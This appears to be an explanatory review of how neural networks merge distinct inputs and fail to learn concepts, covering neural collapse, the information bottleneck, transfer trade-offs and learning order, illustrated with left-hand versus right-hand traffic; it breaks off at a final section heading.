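# How learned models collapse into a few categories and lack concepts they need

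## What it means for a model to have or lack a concept

A model learns to separate the inputs that its training rewards it for separating. A classifier trained to name dog breeds has different internal states for a beagle and a basset hound, but often has nearly the same state for two beagles in different rooms. This is usually an advantage, since the room has no bearing on the breed, but it becomes a fault when the model is used for a task that depends on the room. The difference between the rooms may be missing from the model's internal state, or it may be present but have no effect on what the model does.

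Traffic keeps right in France and the United States, and left in Britain, Japan and Australia. Suppose engineers train a driving model only on road scenes from countries where traffic keeps right. The model may drive well in all of those countries, but this would not show whether it has a concept of the driving-side convention, the rule that traffic keeps left or keeps right in a given place.

### Representations, distinctions and concepts

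A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using weights adjusted during training, and passes on a new list. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations. Together they form a vector, the input's representation at that layer, so a street scene has a different representation at each layer. Kenny (2024) describes a driving planner with a similar staged structure: a scene encoder processes the road scene, a trajectory generator produces possible paths, and later components assess each path against the scene.

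Machine-learning researchers call any such vector a representation, whatever it contains, but philosophers tend to require more. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews how several fields use the word. On the loosest view, any internal state that carries information about something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Stricter views require the information to be relevant to the system's goals, to be in a format the rest of the system can read, or to actually affect behaviour. Using the word loosely is harmless as long as the stricter claims are given different names.

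A distinction is a difference between inputs that a task may require the model to respond to, such as wet or dry roads, or left-hand or right-hand traffic. A concept is a distinction that the model encodes in a form it can apply to new cases. A memorised list of which training clips came from Britain is not a concept, because the model could not use it to classify a new clip.

Whether a model seems to have a concept also depends on which distinction is tested. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Othello, a board game played with black and white discs. Researchers trained simple linear classifiers to read the state of the board from the activations of a network that had learned from game records. The classifiers were right 62–75% of the time when distinguishing white from black, but reached 99% accuracy at the fourth of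 seven layers when distinguishing "mine" from "yours". A driving model might similarly encode "my side of the road" and "the oncoming side" without encoding left and right. Lee and colleagues conclude that claims of this kind must specify the model, the layer, the feature and the data. Without these details, the claim that a model has the concept of left-hand traffic is too vague to test.

### Three ways to drive on the correct side

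A model trained only on French and American roads could keep to the correct side by always steering towards the right half of the road, whatever the scene shows. Nothing inside it would then vary with which side of the road people drive on.

The model could instead follow visible cues to lane direction, such as painted arrows, the way other cars are facing, and the side of the centre line on which traffic approaches. Or it could have an internal variable for which side of the road people drive on locally. It would set that variable from evidence such as a road sign or the name of the country, and use it wherever the side of the road mattered.

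On a busy French road all three produce the same steering. They come apart in Britain.

| How the model keeps to the correct side | Busy, marked road in France | Busy, marked road in Britain | Empty, unmarked lane in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed habit of keeping right | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Following visible lane directions | Correct | Correct | Nothing to follow |
| Internal variable for the convention | Correct | Correct | Correct, if earlier evidence set the variable |

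A driving model has the concept "drives on the left" only if it has an internal variable for which side of the road traffic uses. A model that just follows visible lane cues might get through most of central London without this variable. The variable lets a model apply one piece of evidence to many decisions. A single sign at the ferry port could change which side of an unmarked lane the car takes, which way it goes round a roundabout and on which side it overtakes, whereas a lane-follower needs a new visible cue for each. Footage from countries that drive on the right would not lead a model to form the variable, because its value would never change. If the model has one anyway, it probably came from another source, such as text about countries.

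Models often reach correct answers by unexpected routes, so the table should not seem contrived. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples. Image models tend to recognise elephants more by the texture of their hide than by their shape, and some identified fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. The fish detector is in much the same position as the lane-follower, because it works only when the fingers are in the picture.

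### Encoded, used and expressed

A model encodes the driving convention if its activations carry information about whether traffic keeps left or right. It uses the convention if that information affects its later computation. It expresses the convention if its output shows which side traffic keeps to. These are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the next.

Networks often encode information they do not use. Streets in London and Paris differ in hundreds of visible ways, and a network may preserve some of those differences for no particular reason. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that representations of sentences can carry linguistic properties that the network's main task does not need. In a vision example from Baker and colleagues, a linear decoder could read an object's pose from the intermediate layers of a network trained only to categorise objects,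 though not from its input or output layers. So a probe, a small classifier trained on another model's frozen activations, might detect left-hand traffic in a driving model that does not use that information to steer.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) examines how a property influences a model's behaviour, not only whether it can be extracted. It removes the property from the activations and measures what changes. According to the summary in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), it found no correlation between how well a conventional probe performs and how important the property is to the task.

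Philosophers have used the same separation to set criteria for when a model represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, divides a network into an upstream part, which turns the input into a vector of activations, and a downstream part, which turns that vector into the output. She proposes that the activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if they can misrepresent the property. The test for use is to reduce the information about the property, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and check whether performance drops. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives two similar conditions: some part of the model must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or manipulating that part must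 change the role the concept plays in the prediction.

Researchers disagree about whether something must be capable of being wrong to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves this requirement out, on the grounds that a test for representation does not need it. Harding argues that the requirement is useful because it explains failures, and the driving case gives her view some support. Suppose two cars both drive on the right in Dover. One drives by habit and has no state that concerns the British convention, so none of its states can be mistaken about it. The other has a variable for the convention, wrongly set to "right". Both cars make the same steering errors, but an engineer can repair only the second by correcting a single value.

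A model can also use a concept without expressing it, which is easier to overlook. For example, a planner might score candidate paths and take the one with the highest score. Signs of left-hand traffic might raise the score of the left-keeping path from 0.1 to 0.4 while the right-keeping path stays at 0.6. The convention affects the scores, but the car still drives on the right. An observer who watched only the steering would conclude that the model had no concept of left-hand traffic. The opposite mistake is to infer the concept from correct steering, since the habit-driven car also steers correctly in France.

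### What merged inputs cost

Inputs are merged when they differ in the world but receive the same, or nearly the same, representation. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with electrical outlets that look like faces. If a brain region responded to these outlets exactly as it responds to real faces, its activity would indicate only "face or outlet", and a process that relied on that region alone could not distinguish the two.

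In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied artificial networks that classify handwritten digits and images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For almost any image, they could change the content that determined its class without changing the network's hidden activations.

A model can merge inputs and still do its tasks well. *Learning Internal Representations (PhD Thesis)* (2019) treats the tasks a model faces as dividing the inputs into groups, and a representation works perfectly well for those tasks if it keeps the groups apart and puts everything within a group in the same place. Merging becomes a problem when a new task requires distinguishing between inputs in the same group.

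If a model represents two scenes identically, no later processing of that representation can give them different answers. Let x be a scene, z = f(x) its representation, and g the function that turns z into an answer, whether that is the remaining layers of the network or a new classifier. If f(x₁) = f(x₂), then g(f(x₁)) = g(f(x₂)) for every possible g. Making g larger or training it more doesn't help, because it receives the same input for both scenes.

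Suppose many scenes share one representation, a fraction p of them come from right-hand traffic, and the question is "Does traffic keep right here?" Always answering "yes" is wrong for a fraction 1−p of the scenes, and always answering "no" is wrong for a fraction p. Answering "yes" at random with probability q has an error rate of q(1−p) + (1−q)p. This is a weighted average of the other two error rates, so the error rate is always at least min(p, 1−p).

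With 70% right-hand and 30% left-hand scenes, the best available policy is always to answer "yes", which is wrong 30% of the time. Guessing in proportion to the mix, "yes" in 70% of cases and "no" in 30%, is wrong 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. The best policy's errors all fall on left-hand scenes, and it gets every one of those wrong. If the engineers test only on French footage, p equals 1 and the limit is zero, so they cannot tell from a perfect score whether the two kinds of scene have merged.

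This is a special case of the Bayes error, the term Devroye (1988) uses in *Automatic Pattern Recognition* for the lowest probability of error that any decision rule can achieve. For data with many different representations, *Leveraging Superfluous Information in Contrastive Representation Learning* (2024) gives it as 1 − E[max p(t|z)], where max p(t|z) is the share of the most common answer t among data with representation z, and E is the average of those shares over all the data.

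The error may come from the model's representation even when the camera captures everything needed for the right answer. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) considers inputs that contain enough to determine the answer, so any loss of accuracy comes from the representation. *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference* (Györfi, Linder and Walk, 2023) studies the gap between the best result obtainable from the original data and the best obtainable from a transformed version. If every original scene shows which side traffic keeps to, the error could have been zero, and the merging accounts for the whole 30%.

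One way around the limit is to give the model another input, because the limit applies only to what the model computes from z alone. If the model also receives the car's position on a map, or a prompt that names the country, two scenes with the same z no longer give it the same input. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) contains the matching theorem that the Bayes error is above zero exactly when identical inputs have different labels.

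The model needs a way to receive the extra information. McDermott, Pollet and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding and Building "Any-task inference" Capable Foundation Models*, contrast language models, which accept a prompt, with models that forecast a patient's future from health records, which generally do not. They also count a vague task description as a source of error that no later component can remove. For example, a model told to "drive to the station" cannot tell from that instruction which country the station is in.

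The merging can also be incomplete. Suppose that 70 of 100 scenes are right-hand and 30 are left-hand, and that 60 of the 100 show oncoming traffic and get representations that differ by side. The other 40 merge, and 12 of those are left-hand, so the minimum error is 12%, down from 30% when all 100 merge.

But partial separation lowers the error only where it changes the best guess. Suppose the representation divides the same 100 scenes into two groups of 50, one with 40 right-hand and 10 left-hand scenes and the other with 30 right-hand and 20 left-hand. The grouping carries some information about the convention, but "right" is still the better guess in both groups, so the error stays at 30%.

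The strict limit does not apply to inputs with nearly the same representation, because a sensitive enough reader could separate them, but the model's own layers may be unable to. Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which represents its contents only for someone who holds the key.

### Four meanings of "collapse"

Mode collapse is a fault of generative models in which the output covers only some of the kinds of example in the training data. Model collapse is the decay that can occur when developers train a model on the output of other models. Casual usage calls both "mode collapse". The essay *you are not immune to mode collapse*, for example, uses the term for an image generator that draws too many dogs and for a successor that learns from those pictures and draws even more. Representation collapse means that a network maps all inputs to one point, so predictions based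 on that representation can reflect only how common each answer is overall. Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier's last-layer representations to shrink, late in training, to a separate point for each class.

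## How training on labels merges the examples inside a class

An image classifier's training loss depends only on the scores it gives each label, so the correct output is the same for a beagle in a kitchen and a beagle in a garden. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) named the resulting effect neural collapse and documented it on seven image datasets in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*.

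### What happens in the last layer

The layers of such a network turn an image x into a vector h(x), the last-layer representation. A linear classifier then computes a score w_c·h(x) + b_c for each class c, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three standard designs (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on datasets with equal numbers of images in each class. They kept training long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly.

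Training still changes a network in this period because cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, never reaches zero. Cross-entropy is −log of the probability that the network assigns to the right class. If there are three classes and the right one scores 6 points higher than each of the others, the loss is log(1 + 2e⁻⁶), or about 0.005, and a wider gap would lower it further.

At intervals, Papyan and colleagues passed the training images through each network and computed the average vector of each class and the average over all images. They then compared the spread of images around their own class average with the spread of the class averages. Four things happened as training went on:

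- NC1: the spread of images around their own class average shrank towards zero, relative to the spread between classes.
- NC2: the class averages, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as those two conditions allow.
- NC3: the classifier's weight vector for each class came to point the same way as that class's average.
- NC4: picking the highest-scoring class became the same as picking the class with the nearest average.

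NC1 is the merging of examples inside a class. Papyan and colleagues also proved that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 when the classifier is optimal for the features it receives.

The change mostly helped on the original task. Between the point of zero training error and the end of training, test accuracy rose by a median of 0.35 percentage points. On ImageNet, however, it fell from 65.4% to 64.5% for the ResNet and from 65.0% to 62.4% for the DenseNet. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes neural collapse as often beneficial.

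### Three classes and ten classes

Let m_c be the average of class c minus the overall average. With equal class sizes the C vectors m_c sum to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero as well. If every m_c has length r and every pair meets at the same angle θ, expanding the square gives

C r² + C(C−1) r² cos θ = 0, and therefore cos θ = −1/(C−1).

For C = 3, the cosine is −1/2 and the angle is 120°, so the class averages form an equilateral triangle. For C = 10, the cosine is −1/9, the angle is about 96°, and the figure spans nine dimensions. For the thousand classes of ImageNet, the cosine is about −0.001, so the angle is almost a right angle. The general shape is called a simplex equiangular tight frame.

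A common test for this geometry, checking whether the average cosine equals −1/(C−1), is nearly worthless. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) points out that any C centred vectors of equal length pass it, whatever the network has learned. For example, four vectors pointing from the centre of a square to its corners have cosine 0 between neighbours and −1 between opposite corners. The six pairs average −2/6, which is the −1/3 that the formula gives for C = 4, even though the angles are not equal. Evidence for collapse has to show that the individual cosines agree. Papyan and colleagues did check this, and found that the standard deviation of the cosines fell towards zero.

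### Why the loss favours merging

Papyan and colleagues trained with weight decay, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. Most theoretical explanations of neural collapse put a similar penalty into a simplified model, the unconstrained features model, which treats each image's last-layer vector hᵢ as a free variable. With N images and a penalty strength λ, the quantity to minimise is

(1/N) Σᵢ CE(W hᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)(Σ_c ‖w_c‖² + Σᵢ ‖hᵢ‖²),

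where CE is the cross-entropy for image i with label yᵢ, and W holds the classifier's weight vectors.

With W fixed, each image labelled "beagle" adds the same function of its own vector h to the objective, namely the cross-entropy for "beagle", divided by N, plus (λ/2)‖h‖². Cross-entropy is convex in h and the squared length is strictly convex, so their sum is lowest at exactly one vector. When the objective is minimised, every beagle image's h therefore equals that vector, whether the dog is in the kitchen or the garden.

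The same penalty also spaces the classes apart, because widening the angles between them lowers the loss without lengthening the vectors. Suppose each image's vector has length a and lines up with its class's classifier vector, of length b, as in NC3. If the angle between any two classes is θ, the correct score beats each of the others by ab(1 − cos θ). For three classes, this gap is ab at 90° and 1.5ab at 120°. With ab = 4, the gaps are 4 and 6, and the losses are about 0.036 and 0.005.

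This comparison shows the direction of the pressure but doesn't prove that the simplex is optimal. *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* (Yang, Steinhardt and Hu, 2023) lists about ten papers that prove collapse in the unconstrained features model under various conditions. It also points out a weakness of the model, which leaves out the images because it treats the vectors as free variables. A real network has to compute h from pixels, and it may be unable to map photos of two very different beagles to the same point, or may take a very long time to do so.

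Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) partly close this gap in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*. They analyse residual networks and transformers, the design behind most language models, and take the data into account. They prove that the solutions with the lowest regularised loss are approximately collapsed, and more nearly so as the network gets deeper. A particular training run may never reach one of these solutions.

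### Left-hand and right-hand roads under one label

Suppose engineers train a classifier on street photographs with three labels: "road", "field" and "car park". Half of the road photographs come from Britain and half from France. If the network collapses fully, every road photograph has the same last-layer vector. Anything that reads only that vector cannot tell British roads from French ones, so the error limit for merged inputs applies. The three class averages also sit at 120° to each other, which makes "road" as far from "car park" as from "field", although roads look much more like car parks than fields.

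If the same images were labeled with "left-hand road" and "right-hand road" as separate classes, there would be four classes, with a cosine of −1/3 between any two. The two kinds of road would then be as far from each other as either is from a field.

The prediction is weaker for photographs outside the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, collapsed on the training images but not on the test images. According to Yang and colleagues, however, Galanti, György and Hutter (2021) found that collapse carries over to test images and even to new classes. So a new photograph of a London street may land near the road point rather than exactly on it.

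### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 2000, gives a more general reason for a representation to keep only what predicts the label. Let X be the input, Y the label and T the representation. The objective is

min I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

I denotes mutual information, the number of bits of information one variable provides about the other. The first term penalizes all the information T retains about the input, while the second, weighted by β, rewards the information T contains about the label.

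Suppose there are four equally common kinds of photograph: a British road, a French road, a British field and a French field. The label is "road" or "field", and β is 3.

| What T retains | I(X;T) | I(T;Y) | Objective at β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Country only | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Road or field only | 1 bit | 1 bit | −2 |
| Both | 2 bits | 1 bit | −1 |

The score is lowest when the representation keeps "road or field" and drops the country, because keeping the country would add one bit without helping to predict the label. If the label also named the country, keeping both would give the lowest score, 2 − 3 × 2 = −4. The best representation for one label can therefore be the wrong one for another.

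Standard training does not minimise this objective, and researchers disagree about whether networks behave as if it did. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) recounts that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby claimed in 2017 to see two phases, in which I(T;Y) first rose as the network fitted its data and I(X;T) then fell as the network compressed its inputs. They argued that this compression made networks generalise better. According to *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* (2019), critics found a compression phase only in networks with activation functions such as tanh, which flatten for large inputs. *Information Bottleneck Theory on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found no such phase in standard image networks, even with tanh.

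Part of the dispute is about how to measure I(X;T). Researchers often estimate it by sorting activations into bins and treating all values in a bin as equal. If two photographs produce activations of 0.991 and 0.994 in a tanh neuron, bins of width 0.01 count them as the same value, which lowers the estimate. But the neuron still responds differently to the two photographs, and a later layer could in principle amplify the difference. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory* (2021) cites work that attributes the two phases to this binning.

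Researchers agree more about clustering. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) cites a finding that the fall in mutual information is essentially the same thing as representations clustering in space. According to *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks* (2023), Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) saw compression consistently only in the output layer. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) goes further and explains the compression phase as a result of neural collapse. The bottleneck objective shows which distinctions a network could drop without losing information about the labels, but it does not establish that a trained network has dropped them, especially in its earlier layers.

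### What merging costs a later task

In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) measured how the loss used in training affects how well a network's features transfer to other datasets. They trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks per loss. They then froze each network and trained a new linear classifier on its last-layer features for each of eight other datasets, including datasets of food dishes, bird species and car models.

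For each loss they also computed a class separation score, one minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall. A score of 0 means that images of the same class are no closer together than any others, and 1 means that each class has shrunk to a point. Five of the nine losses show the pattern, with the car dataset as the later task:

| Loss | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Cars, frozen features | Cars, whole network retrained |
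|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 77.0% | 0.349 | 60.3% | 91.3% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.420 | 54.8% | 91.2% |
| Sigmoid cross-entropy | 77.9% | 0.427 | 56.1% | 91.8% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.641 | 36.7% | 91.3% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.845 | 15.3% | 91.4% |

Losses that separated the ImageNet classes more tended to have lower average accuracy on the later tasks (rank correlation −0.93). Ordinary cross-entropy separated the classes least and gave the best features for most other tasks.

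Losses differ from one another in many ways, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting within one loss, the temperature of cosine softmax. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.634 to 0.770 and accuracy on cars fell from 38.6% to 25.7%.

Merging does no harm when the later task uses the same classes as the original training. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained a classifier for the ImageNet classes on a limited set of images, the features that separated the classes more did better. The dataset of cat and dog breeds was a partial exception to the general pattern, probably because 25 of its 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

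When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on the new task, the gap on cars disappeared (last column of the table). Networks trained with different losses had similar representations except in roughly the last third of their layers. A team that finds left-hand and right-hand roads merged in the last layer might therefore recover the distinction from an earlier layer, or by retraining with labels that mark it. The study covers medium-sized image classifiers, and Kornblith and colleagues expect that larger datasets with more labels could reduce the trade-off.

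Some training methods explicitly pull the members of a class together. Contrastive learning trains a network to give two examples similar vectors if they count as a match and different vectors if they don't. In the self-supervised form, a match is two altered copies of the same photograph. In the supervised form, any two photographs with the same label also match, so the network is trained to give similar vectors to a British road and a French road. *A Theoretical Framework for Preventing Class Collapse in Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes a frequent result called class collapse, in which every example of a class gets the same vector, and reports that it makes the features markedly less useful for other tasks.

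A network can minimise the supervised loss and still keep subclasses apart. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) constructs solutions that do this, but proves that the minimising solution with the smallest norm collapses the subclasses. It also finds that networks trained by gradient descent learn subclass features early and later unlearn them, and suggests that a preference for simple solutions is the likely cause. One remedy is to add a self-supervised term, which still separates examples within a class, such as two British roads. *Perfectly Balanced* (2022) cites experiments in which mixed losses of this kind improved transfer from coarse classes to finer ones.

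### Recovering fine classes from coarse labels

A class can look collapsed and still have structure inside it. Yang and colleagues merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the merged labels until it converged, and confirmed that its last layer showed the usual signs of neural collapse, with five clusters in the expected arrangement.

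Yang and colleagues then tried to recover the ten original classes from the variation remaining within the merged classes. Within each merged class, they reduced the vectors to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that keeps neighbouring points together, and split the points into two clusters. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the cluster from the network's original vectors. On the CIFAR-10 test set, this classifier predicted the original class correctly more than 93% of the time, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. They had to specify that each merged class had two parts, and they matched clusters to class names in whichever way scored best. But they didn't use any image's original label to train the network or the classifier.

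The subclusters were still there after 1,000 passes through the data. Yang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse, splitting each CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels. Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters that reflected similarities between the images. They later moved towards twenty clusters, one for each label, but traces of the original ten remained.

How different the merged things look probably explains much of the difference between this result and the poor transfer that Kornblith and colleagues found. An airplane and a dog have little in common, so a network has to process them differently even to give them the same label. Yang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes come in twenty natural groups. When they trained a network on the group labels, bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses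 and trains separated from the bicycles. When they grouped the hundred classes at random, the classes inside a group separated much better.

Left-hand and right-hand roads are more like bicycles and motorcycles than like airplanes and dogs, because the two scenes contain the same kinds of object in a different arrangement. The difference between them is therefore unlikely to survive training by accident, though these experiments didn't test it. The fine structure also depended on the network, appearing in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it was stronger with some learning rates and weight decay settings than with others.

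Even where the distinction survives, the classifier trained with the network doesn't use it. The airplane–dog network encodes the difference between airplanes and dogs but gives both the same answer, and only a new classifier can separate them.

### Language models collapse less

A language model also trains on labels. The label at each position is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In long texts, almost every context is unique, so it appears with only one next token. Neural collapse theory would then predict that the model's representation of a context reflects only that token. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied this puzzle in *Structure Before Collapse*, using small transformers and artificial languages.

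In the simplest language Zhao and colleagues used, an input such as "dark red, small circle" has the label "red circle". There are 800 inputs and eight labels, one for each combination of two colours and four shapes. A collapsed model would place "red circle" as far from "red square" as from "blue star", while a model that had learned the structure would place the two red labels closer together. Zhao and colleagues compared the models' representations with both patterns throughout training. Early on, the representations matched the shared colours and shapes, in some models almost perfectly, even though the labels didn't show which classes had a colour in common. By the end, after 10,000 passes through the data, that match had weakened and the models had moved towards the collapsed pattern. Larger models matched the shared colours and shapes more closely early on, and later moved further towards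 collapse.

Zhao and colleagues warn that real language models mostly see each text only once, so they may never reach the late stage at which the structure disappears. Abrahao's measurements suggest that they don't reach it. He examined 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and grouped their internal states by the token that came next. Variation among states that preceded the same token made up 79–91% of the total variation in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it was 69%. Full collapse would have reduced it to zero. Differences between broad categories of token accounted for only 4–12%, again except in GPT-2 XL.

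Abrahao attributes this to the task, which requires variation inside a category. For example, "left" and "right" belong to the same broad category, and only the context determines which word completes "In Britain people drive on the ..." and which completes "In France people drive on the ...". A model that merged the two contexts would be wrong about one of them. Abrahao proves, for categories of two tokens, that the representations must spread out at least in proportion to the information that context gives about the choice. An image classifier with the single label "road" does not need to distinguish one road from another.

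More variation within a category does not necessarily mean more useful information. In a preprint by one author, total variation within categories showed no relation to how much the choice of token depended on context. That dependence correlated instead with the much smaller spread between the average states of different tokens, at about 0.76 after controls. The models studied were far smaller than current commercial ones.

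### Human categories and model categories

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variation that language models keep includes the distinctions people make inside a category. It compared more than 40 models with three classic psychology datasets from the 1970s, which together contain 1,049 items in 34 categories. The datasets include human ratings of how typical each item is of its category. For example, people rate a robin as a very typical bird, but not a bat.

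Shani and colleagues clustered each model's vectors for the items into as many groups as people had used. They compared the clusters with people's groups using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. The average score was about 0.45 for the models' input vectors and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size.

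Agreement with people was much weaker inside the categories. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's vector was to that of its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated this closeness with human ratings of typicality. The correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most models built to generate text. The layers that separated categories best tended to match the typicality ratings less well than the input layer.

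Their broadest claim is that models compress more aggressively than people do. They score a grouping C of the items X by

L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from their group's centre),

with β set to 1. The first term counts the bits that the grouping retains about which item is which. Eight items in two groups of four retain 1 bit, and eight items in groups of their own retain 3. Lower values of L mean a better balance between few bits and tight groups, and the models' groupings scored lower than the human ones at every number of groups tested.

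That comparison favours the models. The clustering method, k-means, minimises the squared distances that make up the second term, in the model's own vector space. Human categories were not fitted to that space, so we would expect them to score worse there even if people and models compressed equally. Shani and colleagues also found no correlation between L and the models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

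The weak typicality results are harder to dismiss, but they come from one simple measure, the angle between two vectors. A model could encode how typical a robin is of birds in some other direction, which this measure would miss. Shani and colleagues also couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, because their method requires access to internal vectors.

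## Why some distinctions are never learned

Some distinctions never form in a model because of gaps in the data, limits on the network or the training objective. Several of these causes can affect the same model. A classifier that merges British and French roads under one label is a different case, because it has trained on both.

### The distinction never varies in training

Suppose a model predicts where to drive, with y = +1 for the right half of the road and −1 for the left half. Its prediction is ŷ = b + ws, where s is 0 in places where traffic keeps right and 1 where it keeps left. If the loss L is half the squared error, the gradients are

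∂L/∂b = ŷ − y and ∂L/∂w = (ŷ − y)s.

In French footage s is always 0, so the gradient for w is always zero. Training moves b to 1 and leaves w where it started. If w started near zero, the model also drives on the right in Britain, where driving on the left would require w = −2. This example gives the model s as an input, but a real network would have to compute s from pixels or text, and French footage provides no gradient towards doing so.

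A handful of British clips may not be enough to fix this. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out when a simple network learns a category hidden in a noisy table of items and features. Suppose K_o of the N_o items belong to the category, and K_f of the N_f features are typical of it. Typical features occur in the category's items with probability p, and all other combinations of item and feature occur with probability q. What matters is the category's coherence,

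C = (p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f).

If C is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. When p equals q, the typical features are equally common inside and outside the category, and C is zero however many items the category has.

With 1,000 items, 1,600 features, p = 0.6 and q = 0.2, the first factor is 1. A category of 40 items and 40 features has C = 1,600/1,265, or about 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 20 items and the same 40 features has a C of about 0.63, so the network does not learn it. The formula assumes a linear network, so the threshold would be different for a driving model.

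### Weak distinctions take longer to learn

Saxe and colleagues also derived the order in which such a network learns. Their network has two layers of weights and computes ŷ = W₂W₁x, where the input x identifies an item, such as a canary, and the output ŷ lists its properties. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, splits the correlations between items and properties into patterns called modes. For a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants, and weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose.

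Let s be the strength of a mode in the data and a the strength that the network has learned so far. From small starting weights, a grows according to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ is a time constant set by the learning rate. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and it speeds up as a increases. If a starts at ε, it comes within ε of its final value after a time

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε).

The table compares a strong mode with a weak one, for ε = 0.01.

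| | Strong mode, s = 4 | Weak mode, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to learn | 1.5τ | 4.6τ |
| Share learned at time τ | 88% | 7% |
| Share learned at time 1.5τ | 99.8% | 17% |
| Time to learn with a single layer of weights | 6.0τ | 4.6τ |

If training stopped at 1.5τ, the network would have learned the strong distinction almost completely and very little of the weak one. A mode with s = 0.1 would need 23τ. A network with a single layer of weights learns both modes in roughly the same time (last row), so depth is what causes the strong distinction to be learned first.

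Broad distinctions tend to be stronger because they involve more items and more properties. Saxe and colleagues generated artificial data from a family tree and proved that broader splits in the tree have a larger strength, s. Because a deep network learns stronger distinctions first, it separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. Partway through training, it increasingly predicts that a salmon can fly, because it has learned what animals have in common but not yet what separates fish from birds. A driving model that has learned about roads in general might also apply French driving habits to British roads for a while.

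Other networks also learn in stages. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews evidence that networks first learn differences between class averages, then correlations between pairs of inputs, then more complex statistics. Language models form a subnetwork for pairs of adjacent tokens early in training. However, the review raises the possibility that networks just favour very common patterns, many of which happen to be simple in natural data.

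An image can be broken down into waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) finds that simple image classifiers learn to use the amplitudes before the phases. Moving a car sideways across a blank background changes only the phases. A network might therefore learn that a road has cars on it before it learns which side they are on, though the study did not test this example.

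The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, also affects the order in which a model learns features. In a simplified attention model, *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) finds that gradient descent trains one attention head at a time on the strongest remaining feature, so the loss falls in steps. The newer optimiser Muon evens out the strength of different directions in each update. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) proves that an idealised version of Muon no longer learns strong features before weak ones. This can help a model learn rarer patterns faster, but it may also make the model rely more on misleading cues. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that the noise from small training batches restores the strong-to-weak order.

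### When the language-modelling loss acts on a concept

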